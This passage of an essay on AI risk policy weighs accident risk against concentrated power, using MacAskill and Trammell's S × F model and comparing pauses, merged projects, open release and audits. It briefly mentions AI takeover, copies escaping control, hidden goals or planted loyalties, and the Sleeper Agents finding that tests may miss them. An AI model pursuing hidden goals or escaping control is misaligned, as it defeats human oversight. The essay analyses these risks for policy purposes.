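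The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) replies to him. It agrees that slow adoption is no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It also sees a real risk to poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. But it argues that restrictions would gain little time, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that governments wanting more time would need ever stricter controls on what people can publish and build. It is more open to voluntary tests before a model's release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

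People who don't think AI is a normal technology can also support resilience. The research organisation RAND argues that it becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and more likely to spread from one system to another. But resilience depends on recovery, and people couldn't recover from a takeover they had no means of reversing. Someone who takes both takeover and tyranny seriously therefore has a difficult choice about open-weight models, because releasing them spreads dangerous models and restricting them leaves those models in fewer hands. Legal limits on what officials may do with AI are easier to support because they have neither effect.

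## Whether concern about one kind of risk lowers concern about the other

The choice about open-weight models is difficult because a measure that reduces one risk increases another, which is an offset in *policy*. The offset defined earlier is in *value*, meaning that preventing accidents achieves less if something else is likely to ruin the future anyway. People also talk about an offset in *attention*, where those who start worrying about one danger stop worrying about another.

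The value someone should place on preventing accidents, the policies they support, and how much they worry about accidents can each change without the others. Someone who comes to expect a coup should value accident prevention less, but may find that the audits they already support would help against both dangers. They may also worry about accidents as much as before.

### Two ways to lose everything

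Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI accident destroys everything of value and, if no accident happens, a 50% chance that something else does, such as a cruel regime that never ends. Out of 100 such worlds, 20 would lose everything to an accident and 40 of the remaining 80 would lose everything to something else, for a total of 60.

Removing the risk of accidents would spare those 20 worlds the accident, but 10 of them would then get the regime, so the total risk would fall only from 60% to 50%. Removing the risk of the regime instead would lower the total by 40 points, to 20%. Removing both would lower it by 60 points, 10 more than the sum of the two separate reductions, because 10 of the worlds are safe only if both risks are removed.

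As in the earlier arithmetic, the 50% risk halves the value of preventing accidents. But by the same reasoning, making the regime less likely makes preventing accidents more valuable.

The order of the dangers again makes no difference. Accident prevention gains less here only because the accident is the smaller risk.

### From two risks to *S* × *F*

Many of the other risks would leave the future worth less than it might have been, without destroying everything. MacAskill and Trammell's model, which Forethought published, allows for this.

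They separate what an action does before 2100 from what it does afterwards, and concentrate on the later effects. As before, *S* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. The expected value of the future is then

*S* × (value without a catastrophe) + (1 − *S*) × (value after one).

A future after an existential catastrophe is worth about zero, so the second half disappears. The first half still includes worlds that reach 2100 and die out in, say, 2300. Compared with a civilisation that lasts a billion years, those worlds are worth almost nothing, so the model counts only worlds that survive the later centuries too. This adds another factor, the chance of surviving those centuries, but MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody today can change it. A factor that is the same for every option can't affect which option is best, so they drop it. That leaves

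expected value ≈ *S* × *F*,

where *F* is the expected value of a future that survives throughout, as a share of the best feasible. The assumption about later centuries is convenient but far from obvious, since a world government founded this century might well affect whether anyone survives the next.

They count a future's value as "about zero" if it is below 0.1% of the value of the best feasible future. By "best feasible" they mean a future so good that someone would give only a 1 in 10,000 chance to a better one. If only a value of exactly zero counted as a catastrophe, most AI takeovers would lower *F* instead of *S*, because a world run by misaligned AI might be worth slightly more than nothing.

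For illustration, they set *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which makes the future worth 8% of the best feasible. Raising *S* by one point makes it worth 8.1%, while raising *F* by one point makes it worth 8.8%, a gain 8 times as large. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) compares solving each problem completely. Preventing every catastrophe would raise the value from 8% to 10%, a gain of 2 points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would gain the same 2 points as preventing every existential catastrophe.

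These comparisons depend heavily on the estimates. A point of *F* is worth *S* ÷ *F* times as much as a point of *S*. If *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%, at one end of the range that MacAskill and Trammell find reasonable, that ratio is only 1.3. They lean towards higher ratios because, as *No Easy Eutopia* argues, only a narrow range of futures may be close to the best. Someone who thinks any free and prosperous future is close to the best might put *F* at 90%, and a point of *S* would then be worth slightly more than a point of *F*.

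Finding the offset requires comparing the value of the same accident prevention at different levels of *F*. The 8-to-1 ratio doesn't measure the offset, because it compares two different kinds of work. A one-point rise in *S* adds 0.5% of the best feasible future's value if *F* is 50%, but only 0.1% if *F* is 10%. Someone who lowers their estimate of *F* from 50% to 10% should therefore value that rise a fifth as much as before. Work that raised *F* from 10% to 50% would make the same rise in *S* five times as valuable.

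An offset this large may still leave accident prevention well ahead of other causes. If a longtermist thought preventing accidents was 1,000 times better than their best option outside AI, losing four-fifths of its value would leave it 200 times better. The offset matters most to people choosing between preventing accidents and improving *F*.

### Are the worlds that need rescuing worth less?

The same bad government might both make an accident more likely and make the future worse if no accident happened. MacAskill and Trammell illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

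| | *F* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Well run** | 19% | 2% |
| **Badly run** | 1% | 38% |
| **Average** | 10% | 20% |

Suppose people discover that a catastrophe would have happened if someone hadn't prevented it. Out of 100 well-run worlds and 100 badly run ones, 2 well-run worlds and 38 badly run ones would have had a catastrophe, so the chance that this world is badly run is 38 out of 40, or 95%. The expected value of *F* is now 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe was therefore worth only about a fifth of what people would have estimated from the average *F* of 10%.

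This calculation assumes that prevention removes the same fraction of the risk in both kinds of world, so that nearly all the rescued worlds are badly run. That may be wrong, because safety rules, for example, might work mainly where companies obey them. If they worked only in well-run worlds, each rescued world would have an *F* of 19%, nearly twice the average, but there would be few such worlds to rescue.

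There could also be a correlation in the other direction. Nobody knows how much ability a given amount of computing can produce. If it can produce a great deal, AI might improve very suddenly, which would make a takeover more likely. The same computers could also eventually support far more of whatever makes a future valuable, so the worlds where a takeover is most likely would also be the ones most worth saving. MacAskill and Trammell think the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, but admit that this is debatable.

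### What the model leaves out

MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive. If the expected future contained so much suffering that *F* was −10%, raising *S* by one percentage point would make the far future worse by 0.1% of the best feasible value. Someone who expected that would have a strong reason to work on improving the future before trying to raise *S*.

Even that person would have a good reason to prevent an accident that would kill more than eight billion people. Cutting the chance of such an accident by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives on average, whatever happens in the next million years. The model doesn't count these lives because it excludes everything before 2100. MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

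Most people already care about this part of the case. American officials commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. Forethought calculates that, at this rate, cutting a tenth of a percentage point from the chance of a catastrophe that killed all Americans would be worth over $1 trillion to them. An offset could therefore remove nearly all of the longtermist reason to prevent accidents and still leave a very good ordinary reason to do so.

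The model also leaves out how hard it is to raise *S* or *F*. One company can pay for alignment research and one country can stockpile protective equipment, but fair rules for settling space or treating digital minds need many governments to agree. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on *F* is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on *S* but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two factors roughly cancel out. They call tractability the least certain part of their argument.

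MacAskill and Trammell also think the problem of a low *F* has about 100 times the scale of the problem of a low *S*. Multiplying their estimates together would make work on *F* about 100 times better, but they claim only that the two are in "at least the same ballpark". That caution seems wise, because the field of AI safety took many years to build up, and new work on *F* might not pay off before someone builds superintelligence. But AI safety looked hopelessly speculative a decade ago, and they say they were among the sceptics.

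### When a safety measure feeds another risk

The calculations so far apply only if people can reduce each risk without affecting the others. In the earlier example, a 20% risk of an accident and a 50% risk of a lasting tyranny left a 40% chance of a good future. A policy that halved the risk of an accident would raise that chance to 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. But if the same policy raised the risk of tyranny to 60%, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, which is worse than doing nothing. The policy helps only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than about 5.6 percentage points.

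Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks such conflicts are common. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he writes that taking time to build AI carefully conflicts with democracies' need to stay ahead of authoritarian states. A democracy that builds AI to defend itself against those states could then use it against its own people. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says that people who fear concentrated power often propose remedies that assume somebody knows how to make AI obey.

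The table compares the likely effects of five policies. For most of them, the evidence is arguments about incentives, since nobody has observed how the policies affect a takeover or an AI-enabled coup.

| | Accidents | Concentrated power | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pausing development** | Lower, if the pause covers all the leaders | Depends on who pauses and who enforces it | Lower while it lasts |
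| **Merging projects into one** | Unclear | Higher | Probably higher |
| **Releasing models openly** | Higher, if copies can escape control | Lower where exclusive access is the problem | Unclear |
| **Transparency** | Probably lower | Lower | Slightly lower |
| **Outside audits** | Lower, if tests can find hidden goals | Lower, if auditors can report on the owner too | Little effect |

A pause gives researchers more time to work on alignment and governments more time to prepare for automation. One commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that halting development would therefore reduce the risks of mass unemployment and authoritarianism as well as extinction. But a company could pause its releases while continuing its research, which would give it exclusive access to the strongest models.

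Amodei objected that if companies in democracies stopped, those in authoritarian countries would continue, because nobody could enforce an agreement. He preferred to deny authoritarian states advanced chips, which might give democracies a few extra years to build AI more carefully. He has a financial interest in the question, since Anthropic sells AI, but enforcement would be difficult. A worldwide pause would need inspectors who could look inside every large data centre, and whoever controlled those inspectors would have considerable power.

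### One project or several?

Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of building a system that takes over. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. Merging the five into a single project with a 5% chance would cut the risk by more than three-quarters.

The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because the companies train their systems in similar ways. A merger could also change how the project behaves, as *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, discusses. Western companies would no longer have to race one another, but they would also lose the incentive to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible than their rivals. Governments might be able to reduce the worst effects of racing through regulation, without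 a merger.

The effect on the race with China is even harder to predict. Pooling computing power could give the United States a bigger lead, and therefore more time to slow down when the technology became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. American leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop.

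A single project would more clearly raise the risk of concentrated power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to expose a hidden loyalty in its systems, and no commercial reason to sell the best of them. It would probably also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Lawmakers could require it to let many companies sell access to its models, but a later government could repeal that rule more easily than it could abolish competitors.

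Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call the note rough and stress their uncertainty. The earlier calculation supports their caution. They don't expect a merger to reduce the risk of takeover significantly, so even a small increase in the risk of tyranny could outweigh the benefit.

An international project might have fewer of these problems. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls it the best feasible way to govern the move to superintelligence, but lists concentration of power among the main reasons for hesitating. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says that if the first AGI project could turn into a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run it, under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Temporary measures can last, as Britain's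 income tax has since it was reintroduced in 1842, so a time limit would help only if someone could enforce it.

Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, concedes that many separate projects may find it harder to keep safety standards high. People who oppose merging these projects therefore still need a way to enforce common standards.

### Openness, theft and inspection

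Open release has roughly the opposite effects of a merger. It makes exclusive access harder, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A government that later wanted a pause would have to persuade or police all of them.

Stealing a model is like an open release to a single recipient. If developers protect their models well, terrorists will find it harder to get them, and a leading country will have less reason to rush because its rivals can't catch up by stealing its models. But the same security could help a company hide its best model's abilities from courts, journalists and its own customers. Better security therefore makes it more important that someone outside the company can inspect its models.

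Transparency and audits create fewer conflicts between the two concerns. Publishing what a model can do helps outsiders notice dangerous abilities and makes a secret lead harder to keep. The main drawback is that a company that learns it is behind might cut corners to catch up. An auditor could search the same model for a goal nobody intended and for a loyalty that an executive deliberately put there. However, the "Sleeper Agents" experiment gives reason to doubt that ordinary tests would find either. An audit would also do little about gradual disempowerment, which may involve no hidden goal.

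Alignment research has a conflict of its own, since an obedient AI is also more useful to a plotter.

### How one risk can lead to another

Some causes increase several risks at once. A company in a hurry may spend too little on both alignment and security, making its model more likely to misbehave and easier to steal. If ending a race cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% and the chance of tyranny from 50% to 40%, the chance of a good future would rise from 40% to 54%. Cutting only the accident risk would raise it by 5 points, and cutting only the risk of tyranny by 8.

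One danger can also make people handle another badly. Amodei expects job losses and extreme inequality to make other problems harder to deal with, because governments would also be facing public anger and perhaps unrest. He also fears that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues more generally that harms from existing AI can magnify other existential risks. Someone who cares only about accidents might therefore have reason to help displaced workers, although nobody has good estimates of how much difference that would make.

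Because of these connections, reducing one risk does not necessarily make AI safer overall. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that blocking an essential step on one route to catastrophe reduces the risk from that route, but that people must also check the other routes and any weaknesses the routes share. A bank that fits a stronger front door is safer from burglars who enter that way, but it may be less safe overall if it paid for the door by dismissing the night guard.

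### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Critics have often complained that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

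Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

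The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The corresponding ratings for immediate harms rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could easily be due to chance.

One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after adjustment. In the third and largest experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which was also consistent with no effect. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely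 than existential ones.

This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. People can also rate two dangers equally high, whereas a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both. And the study measured concern about immediate harms, not about coups or gradual disempowerment, so it didn't test whether fear of accidents distracts people from other long-run risks.

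*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments also leave open whether talk of extinction changes what governments and funders do. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented harms less visible. Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit partly fits this complaint. Three of its four round tables on risk covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered AI's effects on society.

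President Biden's executive order on AI, issued only days earlier, is evidence against the distraction argument, since it dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. Narayanan, who once believed that argument, has said publicly that he was wrong. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him as saying that campaigners on AI ethics and AI safety have benefited from each other's efforts since that order, despite being generally unwilling to work together.

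*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown while people discussed extinction. That rules out the strongest version of the argument but not a weaker one, since attention to those harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

Distraction could also work the other way round. A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* fears that people who see bias or unemployment as the real problem will draw money and talent away from alignment and be content with AI that avoids those faults. Another commenter notes that people deeply committed to one camp can be very dismissive of the other. Brief surveys of the public may therefore be a poor guide to how campaigners behave.

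Some campaigners hope that immediate harms will win support for measures against the larger ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. It notes that around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, yet the public ranks AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

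The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they expect public pressure over everyday concerns to create demand for broader controls on AI. That might happen, but a message that does well in a test may not get anyone to act. Voters who are angry about chatbots and children could also get a law on only that issue, which would leave the rules for military AI unchanged.
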